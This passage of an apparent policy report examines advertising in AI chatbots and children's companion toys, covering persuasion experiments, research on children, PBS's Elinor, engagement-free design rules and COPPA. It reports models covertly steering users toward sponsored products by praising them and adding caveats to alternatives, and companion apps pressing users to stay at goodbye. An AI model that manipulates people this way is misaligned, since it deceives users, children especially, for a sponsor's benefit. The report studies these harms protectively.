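Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a January 2026 letter in which more than 100 organisations and experts asked toy makers to disclose their product design, data practices and safety testing. Goodacre wants packaging to carry something like a nutrition label, listing the toy's language model, training data and guardrails. Parents could learn from this label whose model the toy uses, but to learn what the toy is for, they would also need its instructions about goodbyes and paid content, and the names of any companies that pay to appear in its conversations or receive data from them.

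## Advertising in chatbots: products and persuasion experiments

Unlike AI toys, general chatbots openly carry advertising, and many children use them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, cites a survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot and 40% mentioned ChatGPT. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes a spectrum of possible formats, from an obvious banner beside the conversation to commercial content hidden inside the answer. Products on the market in late 2026 mostly use the more obvious formats, but researchers have tested the hidden ones on adults.

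### Advertisements below ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the advertisements appear on the Free and Go plans in a labelled box below a reply, and OpenAI is also testing a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. The software matches advertisements to the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation on, can also draw on past chats and stored memories. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) puts reported advertising revenue at roughly $100 million a year within six weeks of launch.

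OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies them using the age on the account and an age prediction. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the prediction may use general conversation topics, the times of day a person uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users whose stated or estimated age is between 13 and 17 in a version with extra protections, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

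This leaves at least two ways for a child to see an advertisement. One is to use ChatGPT without an account, since OpenAI shows advertisements there too. OpenAI promises that these are appropriate for all audiences, which limits what can be advertised but does not keep children from seeing the advertisements. Another is to register with an adult's date of birth. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute did this with test accounts and used them over many days. None of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. On a free plan, such an account would remain eligible for advertisements.

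When OpenAI's software mistakes an adult for a teenager, the error is easier to correct than the reverse. The adult gets an email when their account moves to the teenage version and can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. A 13-year-old whom the software takes for an adult has little reason to complain, and OpenAI can earn money from showing her advertisements. The company may be trying hard to find these accounts, but it has less financial reason to do so than to move adults out of the teenage version.

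OpenAI says advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to the company, they run on separate systems, advertisers cannot alter or rank the replies, and by default the model cannot see which advertisement appears below its text. Some independent evidence supports part of this account. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Emma Lurie and three colleagues, who set up 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. They found the advertisements clearly separated from the answers. To check whether the answers were unaffected, an auditor would have to compare what ChatGPT says about a company before and after that company starts advertising.

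In the audit, accounts simulating lower-income users were also more likely to receive advertisements. The odds fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of household income, which compounds to about 18% over $10,000. Lurie and her colleagues could not explain the pattern, and it does not show that anyone targeted poorer users.

These rules are all company policy, so OpenAI can revise them. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026. Its competitors have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists official positions as of May 2026, when Google put advertisements into its AI search summaries by default and Anthropic said its chatbot Claude would stay free of advertisements and unsolicited product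 placements.

### How Meta uses AI conversations

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to help choose which posts and advertisements they see elsewhere on its platforms. Meta (2025) gave the example that someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may later see an advertisement for hiking boots. The company excludes certain subjects from advertising, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, but the exclusions don't cover details such as a child's favourite film or the name of her dog.

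The announcement did not mention minors. Meta had promised in *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023) that the only information about teenagers it would use to show them advertisements was their age and location. Read literally, that rules out using their chats. But Meta made the promise almost three years before it began using chats for advertising, and when it replied to Fortune about young people in October 2025, it discussed protecting them from sensitive content. Teenagers do see advertisements on Meta's platforms, and whether their AI conversations help to select them depends on whether the 2023 promise still applies.

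Meta blocks users under 18 from its AI characters but lets them talk to its general assistant, according to its *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. To identify these users, Meta relies on stated ages and on software that looks for people who have misstated theirs. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* describes additions to this software, including AI that analyzes images to find underage users.

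Meta made no promise in the announcement about whether advertisers could affect the assistant's answers. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy also allows personalised advertisements inside Meta's AI features. The policy covers users' prompts, the AI's replies, and information that other people give the AI about a user.

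A critic quoted by Fortune worried that using chats to target advertising would give Meta a stronger financial reason to keep people talking. Meta would have this incentive even if it showed no ads in the chats, because each personal detail a user shared could make an ad on Instagram more valuable.

### My AI, a virtual friend with sponsored links

Snapchat's My AI is closer to a companion agent than OpenAI's and Meta's assistants are. According to Common Sense Media, it describes itself as a virtual friend. Snap's *The Future of Ads Is Conversational* reports that more than half a billion people have sent it messages since its launch.

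When a user asks Snap's chatbot, My AI, who makes the best electric guitar, a "sponsored" section for a guitar maker may appear. Snap calls this contextual advertising. If its software detects commercial intent, Snap sends the question to an outside advertising partner, together with the user's country, language, operating system, IP address and whether the user is under 18. According to its page about the chatbot, Snap separately uses what people tell My AI to personalise their experience, including the advertisements.

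The evidence that minors are excluded from sponsored links is old. Microsoft Advertising (2023), which supplied the links when they were introduced, stated that it would not serve them to users under 18. Snap now says only that partners learn the user's age range so that they can provide "appropriate and relevant ads". A partner could use the age range to withhold ads from a 15-year-old or to choose ads suitable for that age. Snap takes users' ages from the birthdays they enter and also infers them from activity on the app. It does not say on its advertising page whether sponsors can affect what My AI says about a product.

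In 2026 Snap announced AI Sponsored Snaps, which let a company place its own AI agent in Snapchat's chat section, where users can ask it questions and get personalised recommendations. Snap prepared the first trial with Experian, a credit-data company, and gave no minimum age in the announcement. A teenager who opens such a chat is talking to an advertisement, though one that is easier to identify than a chatbot friend with a hidden sponsor, provided that the label stays visible throughout the conversation.

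### Selling books through a chatbot

In the main experiment on hidden selling, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 US adults who regularly read eBooks. Each participant searched a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10, and chose one to receive after the study. The software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average these were no better or worse than the others. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

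One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the neutral version of the chat, sponsored books came first in a row of recommendations but kept their original descriptions. In the other versions, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

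| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

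The neutral chatbot did not sell significantly more sponsored books than the search page. Adding an instruction to persuade raised the share of sponsored books chosen by 34.4 percentage points. The conversational format alone had little effect on what people chose, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to build a children's companion that can recommend books. But a sentence in a system prompt can turn a fairly neutral assistant into an effective seller without visibly changing the interface.

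Salvi and colleagues then examined the models' sales tactics. The models praised almost every sponsored book enthusiastically and often linked it to the participant's tastes. They also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an ordinary one, and added caveats to the alternatives. They rarely made claims up outright. Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them predicted a sale more strongly than anything the chatbot said in favour of the sponsored title. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics and some participants may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

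If the same tactics worked in a toy, an inspector who only counted how often a plush rabbit mentioned a partner's film could miss the problem. The rabbit could mention every film equally often and still promote one by describing the others with less enthusiasm. The inspector would need to compare how the rabbit described each film, including the length of the descriptions and the number of warnings.

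#### Whether people noticed, and whether they minded

Among participants who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels, only 22.3% reported any steering, though those who did identified the sponsored books with 80% accuracy. When the model was told to hide its intent, the share who noticed fell to 14.6%. Hiding its intent also made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still sold sponsored books far more often than the neutral chatbot did.

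The "Sponsored" label and the warning helped people detect the promotion, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This does not rule out an effect, since the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also less certain because the labelled version ran in February, a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants.

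The researchers tested whether participants valued their choices by offering each of them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But most participants preferred a dollar to a book worth about $7.40 on average, so many of them may not have cared much which book they got. People are probably easier to steer when little is at stake, though a child choosing between two sticker packs may also have little at stake.

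The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the persuasion versions, including the one with labels, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. A few people evidently felt misled, but most who had kept a book still wanted it. The persuasion could still be harmful outside the experiment. The sponsored books were chosen at random and sold at ordinary prices, but a real sponsor might pay to promote something worse or more expensive.

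*Just Ask for a Table* recounts an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper's main finding is that users could counter the sponsored recommendations in twelve models by briefly asking for a table. An adult could learn to make that request, but a six-year-old asking a toy bear what to watch is unlikely to do so.

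Tang and colleagues' study of 179 participants, summarised in *LLMAdBench* (2026), found that users often failed to recognise personalised advertisements embedded in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies that did not disclose them. User satisfaction, the measure a company is most likely to collect, would not reveal this hidden advertising.

The participants in the book experiment were all adults who had used their chatbot for only a few minutes. We cannot infer from the results how large the effect would be on an eight-year-old, or on someone who had confided in the same character for a year.

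### Robots, cartoon characters and children's games

Research on children has studied parts of the problem separately. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would follow robots that were plainly wrong. Participants had to say which of several lines matched another in length, which most people find easy. Three small humanoid robots sometimes gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant answered.

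The 43 children, aged 7 to 9, answered correctly 87% of the time when alone and 75% of the time with the robots. When they answered incorrectly, their answer matched the robots' 74% of the time. The study's 60 adults conformed to other people but not to the robots, so adults' resistance to a machine is poor evidence that a child will resist it.

But agreeing with robots about which line is longer is different from wanting a product. Each child also faced three robots at once and had no established relationship with them. Some children may have assumed that machines brought in by scientists must be right. A companion would exert less group pressure, but the child would feel more affection for it, and the experiment does not show whether its influence would be stronger or weaker overall.

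A child would also have to recognise that the companion was advertising. Ali, Blades and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's ability to recognize advertisements in web page designs*, showed 401 British and Indonesian children printed copies of invented web pages and asked them to point to the advertisements. The 6-year-olds found a quarter of them, the 8-year-olds half, and the 10- and 12-year-olds about three quarters. These advertisements at least had their own space on the page, which a spoken recommendation does not. Children who grew up with video apps may do better than those in the 2009 study, or they may be so used to promotion that they don't notice it.

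In *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials*, Kunkel (1988) found that children in both age groups studied, 4 to 5 and 7 to 8, had more difficulty telling a commercial from the surrounding programme when the two featured the same characters. The shared characters also made the older children respond more favourably to the product.

A character can change a child's preference without making an argument. In *Influence of Licensed Characters on Children's Taste and Snack Preferences*, Roberto, Baik and colleagues (2010) gave 40 children aged 4 to 6 pairs of identical foods, with a popular cartoon character on the packaging of one food in each pair. The children tended to say that the food with the character tasted better, and most chose it as their snack. The effect was weaker for carrots than for sweets and biscuits. This was a small study of packaging. A companion could do much more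 than a picture, such as explain why it loves the snack and ask the next day whether the child has tried it.

Children already see plenty of advertising mixed with play. *Playful but Persuasive* (Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 free games rated for ages 4 and up, each with at least 50 million downloads and Google's "Teacher Approved" badge. Two researchers played each game for an hour, imitating a four-year-old by tapping whatever stood out and accepting offers without thinking.

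Every game contained deceptive designs, with a median of 5.5 different kinds per game, and 90% had extensive advertising. The two often overlapped. Some games made the player watch an advertisement before continuing, and some placed commercial content within the play. The researchers counted each kind of design once per game, however often it recurred, so the figures measure variety rather than how much pressure a child would feel. No children took part. Still, the results suggest that an approval badge and European consumer law are not enough to keep commercial pressure out of products for preschool children.

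A companion toy could combine the elements that these researchers studied separately. It can speak with the apparent confidence of Vollmer's robots, it has the appeal of a cartoon character, and it can make a suggestion in the middle of a game. The combined effect may be weaker than the sum of the separate effects, because parents hear some of the conversation, children quickly lose interest in many products, and a toy that constantly recommends things may become as boring as any other advertisement. None of these studies tested how children respond to a product recommendation from a conversational companion they have had time to bond with.

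### Would a label protect a child?

The case for labels assumes that the company labels the promotion and that the child notices the label, understands it, applies it to what her companion is saying, and becomes harder to persuade as a result. The label doesn't protect her if any of these steps fails.

Companies and paid promoters do not always disclose advertising. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, classified 751 of the 1,346 advertisements in its data (56%) as undisclosed. A legal duty to label, such as the one in California's Adam's Law, gives companies a reason to look for paid promotion, but an operator cannot label an unnoticed preference that its model picked up in training.

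An advertising label is harder to notice with a toy than on a website. A plush bear has no screen, and many of its users cannot read, so the bear would have to announce the advertisement aloud. It could play a distinctive sound or switch to another voice, but a child absorbed in pretend play may not notice either.

She then has to know what the announcement means. "Sponsored" refers to a contract between companies. A six-year-old might learn that the bear says it before talking about something exciting, and the label would then make the promotion more attractive. "Somebody paid me to say this" is easier to understand, but she also has to realise why praise that someone paid for might not be trustworthy.

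The adults in the book experiment saw "Sponsored" beside the promoted books and had received a warning, but their average detection score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed a book was sponsored without recognizing the chatbot's arguments for it as persuasion. Labels may be most likely to fail children at this point, because a child has to doubt something her companion has just told her while continuing to enjoy its company.

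#### Labels that describe the intent

Other experiments on adults suggest that the content of the disclosure matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. On a 100-point scale, support rose by 12.6 points among those who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no useful information.

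A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, how it would persuade them and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, so disclosing the intent roughly halved the persuasive effect.

It is unclear why this disclosure worked better than the warning in the book experiment. Reading the actual instructions may have made the chatbot's tactics easier to recognise. People may also guard their political opinions more carefully than their choice of a free book, and the two studies measured persuasion differently. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test the intent, the method and the concealment instruction separately, so they cannot say which part made the difference. They also caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

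A warning can also change people's opinion of a chatbot more than their behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 participants, some of whom saw a label warning that the AI was sycophantic. The labels slightly reduced their trust in the AI and their intention to use it again, but had little effect on its influence over them. They felt just as understood and cared for as participants who saw no label. If that also holds for children, a warning label on a companion would leave its main source of influence intact.

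The more effective disclosure might be worded for a child as "The people who made me get money if you buy this, and they told me to say it's great." An older child could probably use this information. A younger child might instead ask for the product to help the chatbot, which she sees as a friend. Only an experiment with children could show which response is more common, and the answer may well change between the ages of 5 and 10.

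These invented figures illustrate how a label's protection shrinks at each step. Suppose companies label 90% of promotions, 70% of children notice the label, half of those understand it and apply it to the companion, and half of those then resist the promotion. The label would protect 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.50, or about 16%, of the children who hear a promotion. Labelling every promotion would raise this only to 17.5%. Better wording would help more, because understanding and resistance are the weakest steps in the example.

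#### Labels for parents, and removing the sales target

These doubts concern disclosure that relies on the child. A parent can read a notice before buying a toy, switch off recommendations or choose another product. Researchers and regulators can also compare a company's disclosure with what its toy says. Disclosure may also discourage the company from using the toy to sell other products. Participants who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A toy maker that had to state on the box that its bear would try to sell films to children might decide not to promote them.

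Removing the sales target looks more promising for the child than labelling it. In the book experiment, the chatbot instructed to persuade sold sponsored books to 61.2% of participants, while the one without that instruction sold them to 26.8%. That difference is six times the fall associated with the label. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives, having independent auditors examine system prompts, and restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use. Separation would be simpler for a toy than for a shopping assistant, because a toy can tell stories without selling anything.

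European rules restrict the use of children's profiles for advertising, which should limit how precisely a company can tailor its ads to a child. Contextual advertising, which uses only the current conversation, doesn't need those profiles, but it may still benefit from the trust a child has developed in the character over months of earlier conversations.

Researchers could test this without selling anything to children. They could let 7- and 8-year-olds play with a harmless companion for several weeks, then have it recommend one of two free sticker sheets, chosen at random. Other children would hear the same recommendation from a companion they had just met, and some children in each group would also be told plainly who had paid for it. About 170 children in each group would be enough, by the usual statistical standard, to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who take the recommended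 sheet. The researchers would need the parents' consent and the children's agreement. They would also need to explain the experiment carefully afterwards, because children may mind learning that their companion was following instructions more than the adults minded about their books.

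## PBS KIDS: talking characters designed for learning

PBS KIDS, the children's service of American public television, has helped build talking characters to teach the science in a cartoon. The best studied is Elinor, the rabbit in *Elinor Wonders Why*. In the conversational version, she pauses the story to ask the child a question, and her reply depends on the answer. Elinor is not quite a companion agent, because each conversation lasts only one episode. Still, most children who tried an early version thought she wanted to be their friend.

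Public money paid for the work. In 2019 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, gave the University of California, Irvine, $300,000 for a two-year pilot with three episodes, according to UCI News (2019). A second grant followed. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to public radio and television, paid to produce the conversational episodes, and a Department of Education grant helped fund the show itself.

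*Elinor's Talking to Me!* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022) gives the main objective as promoting "learning and engagement". Chai's engineers also wanted engagement, but they meant more messages, in conversations that could go on all night. The Irvine researchers measured how much a child talked, smiled and paid attention during a single episode, so Elinor could not raise those numbers by keeping the child there after the story ended.

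### How Elinor asks and answers

The researchers wrote roughly ten questions for each 11-minute episode and matched them to American school science standards. In an episode about a snake, Elinor asks why its skin falls off. If the child doesn't know, Elinor reminds the child of a friend whose old shirt has become too tight, and asks whether the snake's skin is too tight as well. If that fails, Elinor explains the answer and the story continues. If the child stays silent, Elinor offers some encouragement and then explains the answer.

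Google software transcribes the child's speech and sorts it into one of several categories that the researchers prepared, each with its own recorded reply. Speech that fits none of them triggers the hint. Elinor can therefore say only what her writers wrote, whatever the child says. A child who mentions a worry about school will hear about the snake's skin again. This is a poor response to a worried child, but it can't lead her to confide more.

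A second group checked the scripts against the show's style, and ten children aged 4 to 6 tried them with an adult speaking Elinor's part. Another ten children tested the working software. In a later test with 20 children at home, the software put 89% of answers in the right category. Every mistake was a good answer classified as unrecognised, so Elinor never praised a wrong answer. One child who correctly answered "water" in Spanish got an unnecessary hint.

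### What the children learned

In the first randomised trial, 77 children aged 4 to 6 watched an episode about why some liquids are thicker than others. Those who talked with Elinor averaged 16.0 out of 28 on a test immediately afterwards, compared with 13.5 for those who saw the broadcast version. The strength of this result depends on the analysis. *Elinor's Talking to Me!* reports a clearly significant difference, while a fuller account of the same trial, *Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022), puts the difference right at the usual threshold for significance. The trial could not separate the effect of Elinor's replies from the effect of being asked questions at all.

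In a larger trial, *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues randomly assigned children aged about 4 to 7 to watch one of three versions of two episodes. In the middle version, Elinor asked her questions, waited ten seconds and gave the same reply whatever the child had said, as characters in *Dora the Explorer* do.

| Version | Children | Average test score (out of 45) | Questions children answered aloud |
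|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, no questions | 86 | 25.1 | – |
| Questions, generic replies | 79 | 26.9 | 69% |
| Questions, replies to the child's answer | 81 | 28.4 | 78% at the first attempt |

After adjustment for age, language and earlier science knowledge, children who had real exchanges with Elinor scored 0.32 standard deviations above the broadcast group, enough to lift an average child to about the 63rd percentile of that group. About half of the gain came from the questions alone. The replies added 0.16 standard deviations, an effect that was barely significant when the researchers excluded four children with very low scores and narrowly missed significance when they included them.

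As the episodes went on, children became more likely to answer the version of Elinor that responded to what they said and slightly less likely to answer the version that ignored it.

All the children in the larger trial came from one school, and 95% of them were Hispanic or Latino. They took the test immediately afterward, so the trial does not show how much they remembered later. The researchers wrote the test themselves and did not compare Elinor with a parent asking the same questions.

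In the smaller trial, children talking with Elinor looked at the screen 74% of the time, compared with 87% for the broadcast version, apparently because they looked away while thinking. They learned more from the conversational version, so a company that chose between the two by how much children looked at the screen would have picked the one that taught them less.

### Generative storytellers

These trials all used scripted replies. Xu and colleagues note that writing so many branches takes a lot of time and that generative AI could respond to answers nobody had planned for. But they thought it was too early to use generative AI widely in children's media before more research on its safety and educational value.

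Some newer systems follow a planned conversation but let a model generate part of the wording. *ELLA* (2026) describes a robot that tells stories to children aged 4 to 6 at home, then asks a fixed series of three questions with generated follow-ups. Parents later heard their children use new words from the stories in play and conversation. This is encouraging, but parents who hope the robot is working may be more likely to notice signs that it is.

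In one session, a girl liked a story about a pink axolotl so much that she ran off to fetch her own toy axolotl, asking the robot not to go to sleep. The robot called this "a bright pink idea" and went straight on to its next question. "Hold on Ella. Please," she called from far away. A good teacher would have waited, but the robot kept to its lesson plan.

*Tinker Tales* (2026) gives the child more of the lead, letting her move story pieces around a physical board while an AI helps her develop the tale. Evidence on all these designs is still limited. UNICEF Innocenti (2026), the research office of the UN children's agency, finds that AI adoption has far outpaced research on how it affects children.

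### Writing the objective down

The third edition of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* (2025) sets out ten requirements, including protecting children's data, supporting their development and well-being, and being transparent and accountable. The new edition also covers AI companions and draws on a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) adds recommendations for companies but warns against treating them as a checklist for complying with national laws.

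These general requirements have to become specific rules that staff can follow and outsiders can check. Elinor's design and other companies' problems suggest what those rules might be.

The operator would start by writing an objective that states a benefit to the child and can be proved false. "Delight every child" would not work because no result could contradict it. For Elinor, the objective might be that after the episode, a child of 5 can explain why a snake sheds its skin and apply the idea to another animal. A toy with no curriculum also needs an objective, perhaps that the child enjoys twenty minutes of pretend play and then moves on to something else without distress.

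It should sit beside a list of quantities that nobody may optimise for: minutes, messages, days in a row, return visits, purchases, personal facts disclosed and declarations of affection. The ban has to cover reward models, the choice between candidate replies, A/B tests and staff bonuses. The operator may not prefer a version because it increased minutes, but may still record them, for example to notice that a child is talking to the toy at two in the morning.

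Sales staff should have no say over rewards or prompts. But in a five-person start-up, the person who sells the toy may also write its character, so separate departments are unrealistic. A dated log of every prompt and reward change, recording who made it and why, would at least let an outside reviewer see when a sales target influenced one.

Memory is a harder case because it can help a child learn. Figueiredo spent seven weeks studying how Brazilian children aged 9 to 11 used voice assistants and chatbots, with their parents and teachers also taking part. She recommends giving each child a profile that preserves context and tracks progress. A profile can record that a child has understood evaporation without recording that she is afraid of her swimming teacher. Xu and colleagues advise deleting children's voice recordings immediately. Parents should be able to read and erase any data that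 is kept, and any notifications should go to them in the company's name, not the character's.

Elinor's episodes end when the story does, but a companion that can talk indefinitely has no natural ending. Its designers have to provide one through a session of known length, a short closing routine, and a fixed farewell that plays whenever a child says she is leaving. An app that automatically started the next episode would undo much of this.

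Children and parents should review the product before its release and after major changes. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), young children spent two weeks turning their own toys into AI characters. They checked the toys' statements against *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, noticed how confident the AI sounded when it was wrong, and rewrote its instructions. Young children's reviews can evidently cover more than whether they like a toy.

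Parents notice other things, but their approval can't replace the rules. One parent in the Elinor study suggested that Elinor put children at ease by asking their name, their age and whether they like Mickey Mouse. The suggestion was well meant, but following it would have made a public television character collect children's personal details and bring up a Disney brand.

### Three hundred goodbyes

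A generative character has no script to review, so anyone checking it has to sample its replies. Replies to goodbyes are a good place to start, because companion apps have used them to pressure people to stay.

A tester could write 300 goodbyes by combining ten reasons for leaving (such as dinner, bedtime or a friend at the door), five phrasings, three conversation lengths and two kinds of account, one new and one with a month of stored memories. Software would play the child, starting a separate conversation for each goodbye. Two people would then read the replies and mark each one that presses the child to stay, whether by pleading, hinting at a secret, asking a new question or ignoring her goodbye. They should agree on the definition beforehand and count a reply as a failure if either of them marks it.

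Suppose they find no failures. If the toy's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of the bound, which is 1% for 300 tests. A toy with a higher failure rate than this would pass all 300 tests less than one time in twenty. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

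Frequent failures would show up much sooner. At the 26.5% rate that the Harvard goodbye study measured for Character.AI, ten goodbyes would give a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. But even a 1% failure rate would affect many children if the product were popular. If 100,000 children said goodbye to a toy once a day, 1,000 of them would be pressed to stay every day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 goodbyes without a failure, which is feasible when software plays the child.

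The bound applies only to goodbyes like those in the test. The formula assumes that the 300 test goodbyes are independent random draws from the goodbyes it describes, but a tester's list is not a random sample of what children say. Nobody would have scripted the girl who ran out of the room while asking the robot to wait. Suppose 5% of real goodbyes come from children who are crying, the script contains none of these, and the toy begs every crying child to stay. The toy could pass every test and still have a true failure rate of at least 5%. Near-copies also weaken the test, because 300 variations on "Bye, it's dinner time" would cover little more than one situation.

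With parents' consent, the operator could instead sample 300 goodbyes at random from real conversations. The bound would then cover what participating families' children heard in that period. It would no longer hold after the next change to the model, the prompt or the memory, and it would not cover a notification sent the following morning. A company that knows the script can also train its toy to pass, so an outside tester, such as an auditor under California's Adam's Law, should write new goodbyes each time.

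### Money, test scores and attachment

Elinor was expensive to make. The first grant came to $100,000 an episode, or roughly $10,000 a question, although it also had to cover the research. The cost per child falls as more children watch, and spread over a million children, the grant would be 30 cents each. But those children would soon have seen all three episodes, while a generative toy can keep generating new conversation indefinitely. Even the small supply of public money for such episodes is uncertain, because Congress withdrew the federal funding of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 2025.

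Companies could follow most of the design rules without a grant. Leaving minutes of use out of an AI's reward takes no extra programming, though a company that does so may lose customers to one that doesn't. Public funding doesn't remove all pressure to hold an audience either. According to the University of Michigan's summary of the project, more than 60% of young American children watch PBS's shows, and a broadcaster that has to justify its budget will want to keep that number high.

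A learning target can also be met without more learning. If an operator rewarded Elinor for correct answers during the episode, the simplest way to get more of them would be to ask easier questions. Elinor's hints often offer options, and a child who guesses among three is right a third of the time. An operator could also raise final test scores by drilling the exact items on the test, or by reporting the average only for the children who remain after those who struggle most drop out.

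The larger trial guarded against some of this by testing children with different questions from Elinor's, many of which asked them to apply an idea to a new situation. On those questions, the children who talked with Elinor clearly beat the broadcast group, but their lead over the group with generic replies was too small to be sure of. A company making claims about learning should have someone else write the test, repeat the test some weeks later, and account for every child who started.

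The objection about attachment is the hardest to answer because the researchers wanted children to form some attachment. In the smaller trial, Elinor opened with small talk to build rapport, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a one-sided bond with a character could make children more attentive and motivated learners. Brookings worries that a toy that always complies prepares children poorly for other 3- and 4-year-olds, who don't, and wants regulators to ask whether a device adds to a child's human relationships or replaces them. Elinor does reasonably well by that standard. Siblings called out answers from across the room, and some parents preferred to watch with their child, although others saw it as a chance to do chores.

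After one viewing, children who had talked with Elinor were about as attached to her as those who had only watched, scoring 2.82 and 2.81 out of 4. The comparison rests on two survey questions and a single episode, and Xu and colleagues expect repeated contact to strengthen the bond. A toy that a child keeps for a year could produce a very different result.

The 20 children who tested Elinor at home also tended to believe that she would be upset if they didn't help her when she asked, with an average of 3.7 on a scale where 4 meant "definitely yes". Nobody designed Elinor to make children feel guilty, but a child who expects her to be upset may find it hard to leave without answering, and a less scrupulous writer could exploit that. Writers could instead tell the child, before the first question, that Elinor will be fine working it out with her friends if the child has to go.

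## COPPA and the Federal Trade Commission: United States federal rules

Elinor's makers chose to give her a learning objective. American federal law did not require one, and it would not have stopped them from rewarding her for every extra minute a child spent with her. The main federal law on children's technology, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), deals with personal information. It requires companies to tell parents what they collect from children under 13 and to get permission first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes the detailed COPPA Rule and enforces it with the Justice Department.

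### Which toys and apps the rule covers

The rule covers commercial online services directed to children under 13, and other services whose operators actually know that they are collecting a child's personal information. According to the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the FTC decides whether a product is directed to children by considering factors including its subject matter, animated characters, marketing and audience. A plush rabbit sold for ages 3 and up is clearly directed to children, but a general chatbot usually isn't. The chatbot's operator therefore has duties only towards the children it knows about, which gives it little reason to find out which other users are under 13.

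A service directed partly to children may ask users' ages and apply the COPPA rule only to those who say they are under 13. It must ask neutrally, without a preset age. Some commenters wanted stronger checks than a child's own answer. The FTC declined to require them in its latest amendments, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), because it lacked evidence about their benefits and burdens.

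COPPA does not protect teenagers, so it did not cover Sewell Setzer, the Character.AI user, at 14. The rule also exempts most nonprofit organisations, so it probably does not apply to a public broadcaster such as PBS.

### Notice and a parent's consent

Before collecting anything, the operator of a talking toy must send the parent a notice stating what information the company will collect, how the company will use it, and which third parties, or kinds of third party, may receive it. The parent must then consent in a way that makes it reasonably certain the person agreeing is the parent. Acceptable methods include a signed form, a video call with trained staff, and a check of an identity document. An operator that does not disclose children's information to third parties may instead use an email or text message with a further confirming step.

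Parents can also verify their consent by answering security questions, but the questions must be too hard for a 12-year-old in the household. Cayla's question, which was always the sum of 11 and 16, would not qualify. A card transaction is also acceptable if the payment system notifies the account holder. Bondu's requirement of a card number before a free trial might therefore help establish consent, though it also lets the company charge the family when the trial ends.

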